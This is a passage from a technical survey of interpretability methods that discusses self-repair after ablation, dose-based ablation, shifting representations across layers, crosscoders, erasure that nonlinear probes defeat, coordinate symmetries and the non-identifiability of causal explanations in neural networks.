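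This ranking distinguished the eight known backups in GPT-2 Small from the other 133 heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best score based on the intact model alone. Gong and colleagues also tested whether any comparable damage would reveal the backups. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change in the output. Deleting these sets instead gave an AUROC of 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular. Holding the normalisation fixed raised the ranking's AUROC from 0.941 to 0.983, so rescaling does not explain the result. The ranking still contains false positives, and its average precision, which is more sensitive to errors near the top of a list, was 0.557.

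They also tested whether the response matters. After deleting the name movers, they froze the known backup heads at their original outputs so they could not react. The preference for the right name fell by a further 0.57. Freezing the eight heads the method ranked highest lowered it by 0.90, compared with an average of 0.27 for random sets of eight.

The evidence from other tasks and models is weaker. Across twelve tests, the rank correlation between growth and the repair each head carried averaged only 0.12, though it was positive in eleven. In eight other models, adding the method's chosen heads to an incomplete circuit always worked better than adding random heads. It worked better than adding the next-best heads of the same type, a stronger control, in only five of those models.

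### Deletion as a dose

Other researchers question whether these components become active at all. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that what looks like repair is a response already present in the intact model. They start from the observation that "deleting" a component can mean many different changes. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on a false version of it. They measure any replacement value v by its *dose*,

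λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ

where m is the midpoint of the two activations, and Δ is the activation on the other version minus the activation on the statement itself. For the true statement, m = 2 and Δ = −2. The dose is 1 at the original value of 3, 0 at the midpoint, and −1 at the false version's value of 1. Setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −2, so the neuron signals "false" more strongly than it does on the false statement. For the false statement, Δ = 2 and zero gives a dose of +2, which exaggerates the signal already there. So zeroing this neuron doesn't remove the signal. Replacing an activation with its average is neutral for a typical pair, but in their data it produced doses as large as 5.1 in size, because dividing by a small Δ gives a large dose.

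Ahmad and colleagues tested four open-weight chat models on pairs of true and false statements that differed in one fact. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the preference for the right verdict. The researchers set these neurons to a range of doses and measured the contribution of later components, mostly single neurons, at each dose. For doses between −1 and 1, a straight line fitted well:

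E(λ) = own + γλ

A component with a negative slope γ contributes more as the signal weakens, and they call it a *counterweight*. Of 81 later components, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. (They had chosen components linked to words such as "true" and "wrong", so the proportion may differ elsewhere in the network.)

One neuron in layer 38 of Gemma is an example. On true statements, its own term is −0.332 and its slope is −0.727, so in the intact model it contributes −0.332 − 0.727 = −1.06, which works against the right verdict. At dose zero, it still works against the right verdict but contributes only −0.33. A study of deletions would record this 0.73 change as repair. The neuron's contribution turns positive only below a dose of about −0.46, and reaches 0.40 at −1. At those doses, the signal points to the wrong verdict, and the neuron works against that verdict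 instead.

The straight line is an approximation. Ahmad and colleagues fitted it at doses of −1, 0 and 1, then used it to predict the contributions at ±½. The predictions were fairly good, but a curve through the same three points did better, as did joining the measured points. Beyond a dose of −1, the response levels off. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response that Ahmad and colleagues checked, much less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because exchanging a neuron's value between two nearly identical statements should change the length of the residual stream less than deleting a whole head.

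### Do the two accounts conflict?

Gong and colleagues describe the backup heads as dormant until the name mover heads fail, while Ahmad and colleagues describe them as counterweights that respond to the name movers all along. Ahmad and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 Small by varying the dose applied to two of the three name movers. Of the ten later heads that could respond, seven responded linearly, all with negative slopes. The steepest slope by far, −0.89, was for a head that suppresses whatever token the model is about to predict. Five of the seven heads they list as backups also responded linearly, but their slopes were only −0.02 to −0.13.

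The studies' measurements conflict less than their descriptions. GPT-2's backup heads already contributed 0.57 in the intact model, so they were not dormant. Gong and colleagues found that the backups' response grew steadily as more name movers were removed, and Ahmad and colleagues saw no sign of a sudden switch at intermediate doses. This evidence favours a response that is always active over one that switches on after a removal.

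A component with a negative slope may still support the right answer, rather than merely cancel something. For example, a head that contributes 1.7 − 1.1λ adds 0.6 to the right answer in the intact model and 1.7 at dose zero. At dose zero, the dosed components have the same value for both versions of the input, so any contribution that still distinguishes the versions must depend on information that arrived by another route. The own term (1.7 in this example) is therefore the better test of backup. It is negative for the Gemma neuron. For GPT-2's backups it is probably positive, because their direct contribution to the right name was positive before the deletion and larger afterwards. (The two papers measure contributions differently, so their numbers can't be compared directly.) These heads seem to be a second source of the name, and they contribute less while the name movers are working.

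Neither paper rules out a component that is completely inactive until a deletion switches it on. Gong and colleagues prove that such a component can look identical to an irrelevant one if researchers consider only its activation, its gradient and the effect of deleting that component by itself. Their proof doesn't cover the weights that connect components. Ahmad and colleagues used those weights to predict the size of the slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 across the four chat models. But the weights predicted a component's contribution in the intact model about equally well, so they may not provide any information specific to compensation.

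### Joint and timed removals in animals

Neuroscientists have removed signals in two places, or for different lengths of time, to distinguish redundancy from dependence. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on a region of the mouse's motor cortex that is active while the animal waits to make a planned movement. When researchers briefly silenced this region in one hemisphere, its activity soon returned to the pattern for that movement. When they silenced it in both hemispheres, the pattern didn't return before the wait ended. Either hemisphere could therefore preserve the plan and restore it in the other.

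A follow-up by Chen, Kang and colleagues (2021), *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks*, found that this was not true of every mouse. Their mice felt the position of a pole with their whiskers, waited 1.7 seconds, and licked left or right. A linear decoder could predict the lick from either hemisphere, and the two predictions nearly always agreed. In many mice, each hemisphere kept its signal while the other was silent. In others, silencing the right hemisphere barely affected the left, but silencing the left abolished the signal in the right, and neither side recovered it afterwards. Like unit b in the network where b is copied from a, the right hemisphere in these mice held the same information as the left but could not serve as a backup for it. When the researchers touched the pole to the left whiskers instead, the dependence tended to shift the other way, so training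 had probably shaped it.

*Methods matter*, a primer on lesion techniques, gives a similar example from eye movements. Permanent damage to either the frontal eye field or the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure, impairs rapid eye movements only temporarily, but damage to both causes a lasting deficit.

A deletion can also make a component look more important than it is. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) studied Nif, a brain area in zebra finches that sends signals to HVC, an area essential for song. Silencing Nif with a drug badly disrupted the birds' songs within about 20 minutes. But when the researchers destroyed Nif, the birds sang almost normally as soon as they resumed singing two days later. The birds had not practised in between, so they could not have relearned the song.

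Recordings from HVC explained the difference. Destroying Nif on one side immediately disturbed HVC's activity, which then recovered over the following days along with the song. HVC apparently needed stimulation from Nif to work normally until it adjusted to the loss, but it did not need Nif to store or produce the song. Similarly, in rats, a timed lever-pressing skill survived the permanent loss of motor cortex but broke down when the researchers silenced a small part of that area.

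A language model with fixed weights cannot adjust over days to the loss of a signal. The closest equivalent to allowing that time is to remove the information but keep the input to later layers at its usual level, for example by replacing an activation with the midpoint of its values on two matched inputs. If the behaviour survives this but not setting the activation to zero, the later layers depended on some input from the component but not on the information it carried.

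### What a claim about one layer has to test

Suppose a researcher claims that a signal at layer 10 is the network's complete encoding of a variable, and removes it there at every token position. Everything after layer 10 is computed from that layer's activations, so if a later component still supplies the variable, the information must have remained at layer 10 in another direction, position or form. Backup therefore refutes the claim that the signal was complete. Cancellation and rescaling make the signal look less important than it is, but they don't refute that claim.

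A researcher can test for compensation by removing the signal twice with the normalisation fixed, once with the later components free to respond and once with them frozen at their original outputs. If the output changes less when they are free, they are compensating. If it changes more, they may still be compensating, because components that rely on the signal may also fail without it. The comparison is least useful in early layers, which McGrath and colleagues found to have large total effects but almost no direct effect.

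The researcher can then hold the signal at its neutral dose and swap each later component's activation between inputs that differ in the variable. If the swap still changes the answer as it would in the intact model, the component gets the variable from somewhere else. The researcher can also remove the signal and the suspected backup together, then compare the loss with the sum of the losses from removing each one alone, and with equally damaging removals elsewhere.

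Researchers can't test every combination of heads. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three, and larger models have far more. Conditional co-ablation needs only about two runs per candidate on each input, but the researcher must first identify the main components. If a search finds no backup, one may still act on inputs that weren't tested. Rushing and Nanda found that self-repair of the same head could be nearly complete on one token and absent on the next.

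## Information that changes place or form between layers

During a network's normal operation, a layer can copy a signal to another token position, shift it to another direction, or combine it with other information. A probe and an intervention aimed at different layers or tokens can therefore give results about the same variable that seem to conflict, even when both results are correct.

### Counting objects in an image

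A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, treats each patch as a token, and computes its final answer from an extra token called CLS. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count black squares and rectangles on a grid, with one to ten objects per image. The model reached 100% accuracy. They then trained linear probes to predict the count from single tokens, and swapped tokens between pairs of images.

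One pair consisted of an image with a square and a rectangle, and the same image without the rectangle. In the most informative swap, Huang and Chang copied the square's activation from the two-object image into the one-object image at a middle layer, and the model answered 2 instead of 1. The square was the same in both images, so its token must have picked up information about the rectangle.

| Token | Layers | Accuracy of a linear probe for the count | Effect of swapping the token |
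|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Early | Low | Adding or removing an object changes the answer |
| Object | Middle | Weak but rising | Changes the answer, even if the object is in both images |
| Object | Final | Above 90% | None |
| CLS | Middle | Above 90% | None |
| CLS | Final | High | Changes the answer |

The network seems to use information in the middle-layer object tokens that a probe can hardly read, but this may be because the probe had a harder task. It had to pick the exact count out of ten, while the swap only had to change the answer from 1 to 2. Results with more objects suggest that the signal is coarse. In one case, where the original image had three objects and the altered image had only the rectangle, copying the rectangle's token into the altered image raised the answer from 1 to 2, but never to 3. A rough signal such as "there are other objects" could produce this result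 even if a probe could not read the exact count from it. A fairer comparison would train the probe to tell one object from two.

Huang and Chang also offer a simple, tentative explanation for the CLS result. Their swap replaced the CLS token but left the object tokens unchanged, so later layers could still read the original count from those tokens and write it over the new value. One way to test this would be to compare swapping the CLS and object tokens together with swapping each alone. The patterns held across 20 pairs of images, but all the results come from a single trained model.

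### Navigation in a model trained on images

In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch between layers in Chameleon-7B, a 32-layer model that handles text and images with one shared vocabulary of tokens. They subtracted the average image-token embedding from the average text-token embedding, and removed the resulting direction while the model worked on text alone.

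In one task, the model reads a list of steps and turns and must say whether they lead back to the starting point. Removing the direction at layer 5 lowered accuracy on this task by 27.6 points, from 42.0%, and raised accuracy on logical expressions by 5.6 points. On the steps-and-turns task, removing it lowered accuracy by about 21 points at layer 6 or 7, and by at most 6 points at any single layer before layer 5. Removing it at layer 20 had no detectable effect.

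A linear probe distinguished navigation prompts from logic prompts with 100% accuracy at every layer, so it did not single out layer 5. It probably succeeded everywhere because navigation prompts contain words like "left" and logic prompts contain words like "True". Zhang and colleagues therefore trained another probe on navigation prompts alone, to predict whether the route ended ahead of the start or behind it. At layer 5 this probe was 84.2% accurate, compared with 67% for always guessing the more common answer. In most of the other models they tested, the same kind of probe did best at the first layer. No model could have computed the whole route by that layer, so the probe may have been detecting words such as "backward".

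It is also unclear whether the removed direction carries the model's position. The navigation question has a yes-or-no answer, so a model that had only lost track of its position could guess and be right about half the time, but Chameleon's accuracy fell to about 14%. It was below 50% even before the removal, which suggests that the model often failed to give a usable answer. The direction does matter for the task, because removing random directions didn't reproduce the effect, even when Zhang and colleagues matched the amount removed.

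The null result at layer 20 is weaker evidence than it seems because Zhang and colleagues computed the direction once, from the embeddings, and used it at every layer. By layer 20, the activations varied less along this direction than along a typical random one, so removing it eliminated almost none of the variation between inputs. The model may have been using the same information along another direction.

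In the larger Chameleon-30B, the direction from the model's embeddings had no effect on navigation at any layer or strength tested. Zhang and colleagues then computed a new direction at each layer from real images and text. Removing these directions at layers 12–23 cut navigation accuracy from 57.6% to 24.0% but barely changed performance on the logic task.

### Directions that change with depth

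A signal can easily change direction in the residual stream. Suppose an activation is (x, 0) and the next layer adds (−x, x), giving (0, x). A probe that reads the first number now outputs zero for every input, although the second number still holds x. If the layer had added (0, x) instead, the result would be (x, x), and the same probe would still work but miss the new copy.

The logit lens applies the model's last step to every layer, so it does not account for this problem. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the method often fails. In an example from GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave no sensible predictions before layer 21. In two other models, its top prediction at more than half of the layers was often the token the model had received as input. They also found that the directions along which activations vary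 change steadily with depth.

Their *tuned lens* adds a translation step for each layer:

scores at layer ℓ = W · norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

W and norm are the same as in the logit lens. The matrix A_ℓ and the vector b_ℓ form a *translator*, which initially leaves activations unchanged. Training adjusts only the translator, not the model, to bring the resulting predictions as close as possible to the model's final ones. In Pythia 12B, a translator trained for one layer usually worked at nearby layers with a modest loss of accuracy. The loss was larger between layers whose activations varied in less similar ways, with a rank correlation of −0.78 between similarity and loss.

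Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the directions that the lens relies on. They found the directions that most affected the lens's predictions and removed them from the model's activations. Removing these directions tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output too.

The tuned lens can predict the right answer from a layer that hasn't computed it yet, because its translator learns to predict the final output from whatever the layer contains. Suppose a prompt asks for the currency of the country whose capital is Lima, and a layer represents "Peru" but not yet "sol". The translator could map "Peru" to "sol" before the model does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that the tuned lens skips intermediate steps more than the logit lens does.

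Translators don't always help, either. *LatentLens* (2026) trained them on the image tokens of four models that combine a language model with an image encoder. The share of interpretable tokens rose by 1.8 percentage points in one model and fell in the other three. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) trained one sparse autoencoder on all layers of a model. The researchers expected translators to make the autoencoder's features active at more layers, but the features became active at fewer. Aligning each layer with the model's output, as a translator does, apparently does not align the layers' features with each other.

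### Dictionaries that span several layers

A *crosscoder* links features across layers directly. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced it in a note from Anthropic that they labeled preliminary. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reads several layers at once and reconstructs all of them:

z = S(ReLU(Σ E_ℓᵀh_ℓ + b)), ĥ_ℓ = D_ℓ z + b_ℓ

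The matrices E_ℓ are applied to the layers' activations. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and S keeps only a few of the strongest features. Each feature has a single strength in z, but the matrices D_ℓ give it a separate direction at each layer. For the signal that moved from (x, 0) to (0, x), a crosscoder could use one feature for positive x that points along the first axis before the move and along the second axis after it.

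*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) applies crosscoders to snapshots of one model taken during training, to follow features as they form. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) predicts a higher layer's activations from a lower layer's using a limited set of learned vectors, which forces duplicated features to merge.

Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, tested whether a crosscoder's features really span the layers they appear to. They trained crosscoders on eight layers and scored each feature by

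coherence = (sum of its scores at all layers) / (its largest score at any layer)

which is 1 if the feature depends on one layer and 8 if it depends on all of them equally. When they scored layers by the length of the feature's direction in D_ℓ, the average was above 7. They then hid one layer at a time from the crosscoder and measured how much the feature's strength changed. By this measure, the average was only about 2. Demou and colleagues conclude that standard crosscoders mostly learn features local to one or two layers.

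The second score could also be close to 1 when all eight layers carry the same signal, because a crosscoder needs to read only one layer to determine the signal's value in all of them.

Demou and colleagues also trained the crosscoder with its weights tied across layers and left each layer out of its input at random 5% of the time. The second score roughly doubled, and more features had a recognizable meaning, such as US states and cities. But leaving out layers pushes the crosscoder to rely on several of them, so the higher score does not show that more of the network's own features span many layers.

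In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) train the features at each layer to predict the features at the next, then measure how well the two sets match. They acknowledge that training rewards a good match, so they rely on interventions and ablations for independent evidence.

### One representation or two correlated ones

All of these methods can match two signals just because they are correlated. Suppose layers 5 and 15 both carry x. Layer 15 may have received x from layer 5 or recomputed it from another token. The two cases can look identical on ordinary inputs, and a crosscoder would assign one feature to both signals.

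A researcher can separate them by changing the signal at layer 5 and checking whether the signal at layer 15 also changes. If it does, the later signal depends on the earlier one, even if it now has a different direction or function. If it doesn't, the later signal may have its own source. Bhardwaj and colleagues found this second result in their robot model, though their intervention may have missed the direction that carries the information forward.

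*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* reports that removing the discovered concepts lowers a probe's accuracy by up to 93%, which is good evidence that they contain the information the probe uses. To show that a concept at one layer produces the matching concept at a later layer, one would have to remove it from the earlier layer and then run the rest of the network.

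### A product that a linear probe cannot read

Information can also stay at the same layer and token but take a form that a linear probe misses. Suppose x is the property of interest and c is an unrelated feature. The two are independent, and each is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The activation holds two numbers, c and p = xc.

When x = 1, the activation is (1, 1) or (−1, −1). When x = −1, it is (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Both classes have the average (0, 0), so by the theorem behind LEACE, no linear probe can beat a constant guess under a convex measure of error. Every linear score also has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. (A well-placed line can still put three of the four points on the correct side, so accuracy alone could be misleading here.)

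The classes differ in how the two numbers vary together. They always have the same sign when x = 1 and opposite signs when x = −1. Multiplying them therefore recovers x, because cp = xc² = x. A network can do this without multiplying, by taking half the difference between the sizes of c + p and c − p:

| x | c | p = xc | Size of c + p | Size of c − p | Half the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
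| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | −1 |

The absolute value of t is ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t), so four ReLU units can turn the product back into a signal that a linear probe can read.

Products like this arise without any special design. A single ReLU unit that receives c + x outputs 2 if both are 1 and 0 otherwise, which is the same as

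½(1 + c + x + xc)

If x is linearly readable elsewhere in the layer, linear erasure can subtract the term ½x, but the term ½xc remains.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026), a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, derives a more general version of this *product code* and shows that ReLU layers routinely produce it. In a small test network, a nonlinear probe explained 98% of a property's variance after the property's first linear erasure, before any further training.

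A network with a purely linear output cannot use a product code to predict x, because any weighted sum of c and xc is uncorrelated with x. The code is useful only if a later step is nonlinear. When Fel and colleagues gave their small network a linear output, its accuracy fell to 50%, although a nonlinear probe on the same activations still explained 93% of the variance.

### An erased background that returns within two layers

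Fel and colleagues found similar behaviour in DINOv2, an image model. They trained it to tell landbirds from waterbirds using pictures in which every bird appeared on the matching background, land or water. During training, they used LEACE to erase information about the background at block 9, one of the model's later layers. They then tested how well different probes could still distinguish land backgrounds from water backgrounds.

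They define five levels of test, each of which lets the researcher change more of the original linear probe:

| Level | What the researcher tries | Result for the background (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original linear probe | 0.44 |
| 2 | A new linear probe at the same layer | 0.59 |
| 3 | A nonlinear probe at the same layer | Above 0.98 |
| 4 | A probe at a different layer | Linear probes work again within two layers |
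| 5 | A different model that reads the input or output | Says nothing about this network's activations |

The level 3 result shows that block 9 still held the background, though someone who stopped at level 2 might conclude that it didn't. LEACE had made the average activations for the two backgrounds equal, but the activations still varied in different directions for land and for water. A nonlinear probe reached an AUROC of 0.842 even with only the two directions of greatest variation.

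Fel and colleagues propose that the following layers turned this nonlinear signal back into a linear one, as the four ReLU units do in the small example. The two-layer recovery fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because a transformer can also fetch the background from other token positions unless the erasure covers all of them. The network was also still training with the erasure in place, so a trained, frozen model might recover the signal more slowly or not at all. Fel and colleagues claim only to have found information in how the activations vary together, not the exact code from their small network.

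The levels are also useful when a stronger probe finds nothing. In other experiments, Fel and colleagues trained DINOv2 with a penalty for relying on the background, and in some of these a new nonlinear probe failed at the last layer too. Because the probe could compute more than the readout that followed, they conclude that the background was gone from that layer. This is good evidence that the rest of the network could not use the background either, but weaker evidence that no trace remained, since a more powerful probe might find one.

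Level 4 needs care in a transformer because the levels don't mention token positions. A property that reappears in a later layer may have been at another token's position in the earlier layer, so a researcher should probe the other positions before concluding that the earlier layer lacks it.

### Naming the layer, position, probe and inputs

Researchers who claim that a property is decodable should report the layer and token position, the class of probe, the inputs, and whether they trained the probe at that layer or another one. If they claim that the network uses the property, they should report the layers and positions they changed, the direction or subspace, and where they computed that direction or subspace.

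For the counting model, "the CLS token represents the number of objects" leaves out too much. A more precise version is "on images of one to ten black shapes aligned to a grid, a linear probe trained on the CLS token reads the count with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but replacing that token alone changes the answer only in the final layers". Similarly, "LEACE removed the background from DINOv2" is more precise as "after LEACE at block 9, a new linear probe at that block separated land from water with an AUROC of only 0.59". This doesn't imply that a nonlinear probe would fail, or that a linear one would fail two layers later.

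## What mathematics says about a unique representation

An identity claim is the claim that one particular signal is the network's own encoding of a variable. Some kinds of evidence can never establish such a claim, because several different signals would produce the same evidence. The choice of coordinates is the simplest example.

### Changing the coordinates

Suppose a layer's activation is h, and the next layer multiplies it by a matrix W. Take any invertible matrix A, replace every h with Ah, and replace W with WA⁻¹. The next layer then computes

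WA⁻¹·Ah = Wh

so the network's function stays the same. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, made such changes to the last hidden layer of two small image classifiers. Every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine similarity between pairs of activations changed by an average of 0.13 in one network and 0.05 in the other. Some nearest neighbours changed too, typically one or two of the ten closest images.

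Steering vectors and probes change in different ways. Adding v to h before the change is the same as adding Av afterwards, so v becomes Av. A probe w has to give the same reading w·h as before, so it becomes (A⁻¹)ᵀw, where ᵀ swaps rows and columns. Their product survives:

((A⁻¹)ᵀw)·(Av) = w·(A⁻¹Av) = w·v

A change of coordinates can change the cosine between the probe w and the steering vector v, even though it preserves their dot product. Let w = v = (1, 0), and let the change of coordinates A have rows (1, 0) and (3, 1), so that it adds three times the first number to the second. The steering vector becomes (1, 3), while the probe stays at (1, 0). Their dot product is still 1, but the steering vector's length is now √10, so the cosine falls from 1 to 1/√10, or about 0.32. The angle between them grows from 0° to about 72°, although both still do exactly what they did before.

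Adding v raises the probe's reading by w·v, whatever coordinates we use. The cosine between w and v is meaningful only after we choose which coordinates to use. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) prove that, in two or more dimensions, no rule for converting probes into steering vectors is consistent under every change of coordinates A, except the useless rule that sends every probe to zero. Any other rule needs a definition of length and angle.

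Ordinary ablation relies on an inner product without stating it. The formula x − (w·x)w uses the same vector, w, to measure the signal and to subtract it. The formula x − (w·x)v, with w·v = 1, uses separate vectors for the two steps, so its result does not depend on the choice of coordinates. LEACE has this form when it erases a yes-or-no property.

### Why transformers allow mainly rotations

A transformer's residual stream doesn't permit every A, because each layer normalises the stream before reading it. The common method, RMSNorm, divides an activation by a number proportional to its length. The matrix in the example turns (1, 0) and (0, 1), which both have length 1, into (1, 3) and (0, 1). Normalisation would now shrink the first by more than the second, and no fixed change to the next weights can undo a factor that varies between inputs. A rotation Q keeps every length the same, so

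norm(Qh) = Q·norm(h)

and the next layer's weights can undo it. *QuaRot* (2024) uses such rotations to store language models in fewer bits. The same rotation has to apply to every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream, since the layers add their updates in shared coordinates. (Reflections preserve lengths too, and count as rotations here.)

RMSNorm usually also multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, called a gain. A rotation mixes coordinates, so one must move the gains into the next layer's weights before rotating. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proves that if the gains stay where they are and distinguish every pair of coordinates, one can only reorder coordinates and flip their signs. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which rules out flipping the signs of individual coordinates.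 *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) shows how to rewrite LayerNorm as a centring step followed by RMSNorm, which makes rotations possible again.

Sweeney also checked this numerically. Allowed relabelings changed the token scores or other outputs of seven models by at most 0.00013, but flipping signs independently in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, changed its outputs by 105.8.

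| Where the activation is | Changes that preserve the function | Are cosines preserved? |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layer read only by a linear layer | Any invertible matrix | No |
| Residual stream, gains moved into the weights | Rotations | Yes |
| Residual stream with RMSNorm, distinct gains left in place | Reordering and sign flips | Yes |
| Queries and keys inside an attention head | Any invertible matrix on one, with a compensating one on the other | No |

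The last row comes from Yao and colleagues. An attention head computes how much weight to give each position by multiplying a query vector by a key vector, and it uses only the product, as with v and w above. Many current models encode word order by rotating queries and keys. This narrows the choice of matrices, but the remaining ones still don't preserve angles in general.

The angles that Fadnavis and colleagues and Galeone and colleagues measured in the residual stream therefore do not result from an arbitrary choice of coordinates. But a well-defined angle can still be uninformative, as the perpendicular units a and b showed. Claims about a single coordinate of the residual stream are harder to justify, because a rotation can spread that coordinate over all the others without changing what the model does.

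These symmetries relate different descriptions of one network, but a related result covers separate models that make identical predictions. *All or None* (2024) builds on earlier proofs that the final representations of two such models differ only by an invertible matrix, provided the representations have the same number of dimensions and the contexts and tokens are varied enough. If f is the final activation and gᵢ is the unembedding row for token i, then f·(gᵢ − g₀) is the log of the ratio of token i's probability to token 0's. This number is the same in both models for every token because their probabilities are the same. If the differences gᵢ − g₀ span the whole space, these numbers determine f, and a fixed matrix converts the first model's f into the second's.

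So a linear probe that works on one model's last layer has an exact counterpart on the other's. This supports a fairly strong claim that the two models use the same encoding, where "the encoding" means everything a linear readout can recover. Cosine similarities may still differ, since the matrix relating the two layers need not be a rotation, and the result doesn't cover earlier layers.

### The non-linear representation dilemma

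Distributed alignment search (DAS) usually looks for a variable in rotated coordinates. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the search can use any invertible map, including one that bends the space. They proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
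2. Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
3. At every layer, some activation produces each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
5. The network solves the task.

The map can work like a lookup table. By the second assumption, an activation determines which input the network received, so the map can compute the value of the algorithm's variable for that input and store it in a separate coordinate. Swapping that coordinate between two inputs often gives a combination that no input produces. The map then has to turn this combination back into an activation, and it can be defined to give one that leads to the answer the algorithm predicts. The third assumption guarantees that such an activation exists. If a real input produces the combination, the network's ordinary answer for that input has to be right,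 which is why the theorem needs the fifth assumption.

The experiments also found matches in networks that could not do the task. Sutter and colleagues used the sentences in which one person gives something to another, and an algorithm whose only internal variable is the order of the names. In randomly initialised Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, a non-linear map reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy. An untrained network preserves much of its input, as the probes on ELMo's random layers showed, and the map can compute the order of the names from that.

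Sutter and colleagues also revisited the small network that judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. With a non-linear map, the match was nearly perfect in all three layers. With rotations, it was much worse in the third layer, which would suggest that the variable is easier to find in the earlier layers. The most complex map scored over 80% even on the untrained network. One algorithm, which only copies the first object, stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. They suggest that even their non-linear map was too limited for this algorithm, so a match that exists in theory may be hard to find.

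A researcher who allows only linear maps has assumed something about how the network stores information, but one who allows any map can confirm almost anything. The theorem therefore means researchers can't call a signal the network's encoding just because *some* map makes the swaps succeed. They can still make claims about a map they specified in advance, and the theorem doesn't affect whole-state patching, which uses no map.

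### Restricting the map

The usual reply is to allow only linear maps. Some evidence supports this restriction. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reported no known case, as of August 2025, of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do. But linear maps can also mislead. The illusion in GPT-2's MLP needed only one direction. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that linear maps can join causally unrelated features into something that imitates the hypothesised variable. In one of its tasks, a more flexible linear map raised the risk of finding a pathway by which the subject's gender controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. Pure rotations were less prone to this, but they failed on tasks that needed a more flexible map.

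Another reply is to take the map's complexity into account. Pythia-410M began to learn the name task around training step 3,000. A non-linear map with eight layers matched the algorithm almost perfectly from the start of training to the end. Simpler maps succeeded only later, and linear maps improved roughly in step with the model's accuracy. This pattern suggests that training moved the variable into a simpler form, which would be real information about the network. However, Sutter and colleagues have no principled way to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map, and the earlier debate about simple and powerful probes didn't produce one either. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may have learned part of the task themselves.

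I think testing a map on new data is much more informative when those data differ in kind from the training data. The maps for the untrained models succeeded on new sentences, but when Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the match failed, as it would with a lookup table that has no entry for a new name. Steele and colleagues' tests of transfer between types of context follow the same principle. A map that transfers could still work through a dormant pathway, so the checks on mechanism remain necessary.

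### Thousands of explanations for one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the rival explanations. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and then ran two kinds of search.

In the first, they looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that give the right answers when the rest is removed. They found 85 perfect ones. For each circuit, they listed every way to read its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, whose values matched the neurons' activations. This gave 45,543 readings, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

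In the second search, Méloux and colleagues started with two algorithms for XOR and tried to locate each one in the network by swapping activations. Both algorithms fitted perfectly. Even after discarding redundant versions, they found 159 possible locations for the two algorithms combined.

A single circuit can have several interpretations. For example, a neuron whose activation is p + q takes the values 0, 1 and 2 when its inputs are 0 or 1. It computes OR if any value above 0 means "on", but AND if only 2 does. Some of the ambiguity therefore comes from forcing the activation into two values, when it is better described as a count of the inputs that are 1. Similarly, if the output is max(a, b) and both units hold x, each unit forms a perfect circuit without the other. These two circuits conflict only if we expect the network to have a single one. The totals probably overstate the number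 of substantially different explanations, particularly since a circuit that merely adds a harmless connection to another can still count as separate.

Other networks have the same problem. As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one reading, and under 2% had exactly one location for an algorithm. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

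An explanation that reproduces the output or passes every swap is therefore not necessarily the only one. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't solve the problem, since several were equally simple. The record of what each neuron does on each input and after each intervention still holds, because all 45,543 readings describe the same weights.

### Steering vectors that differ but have the same effect

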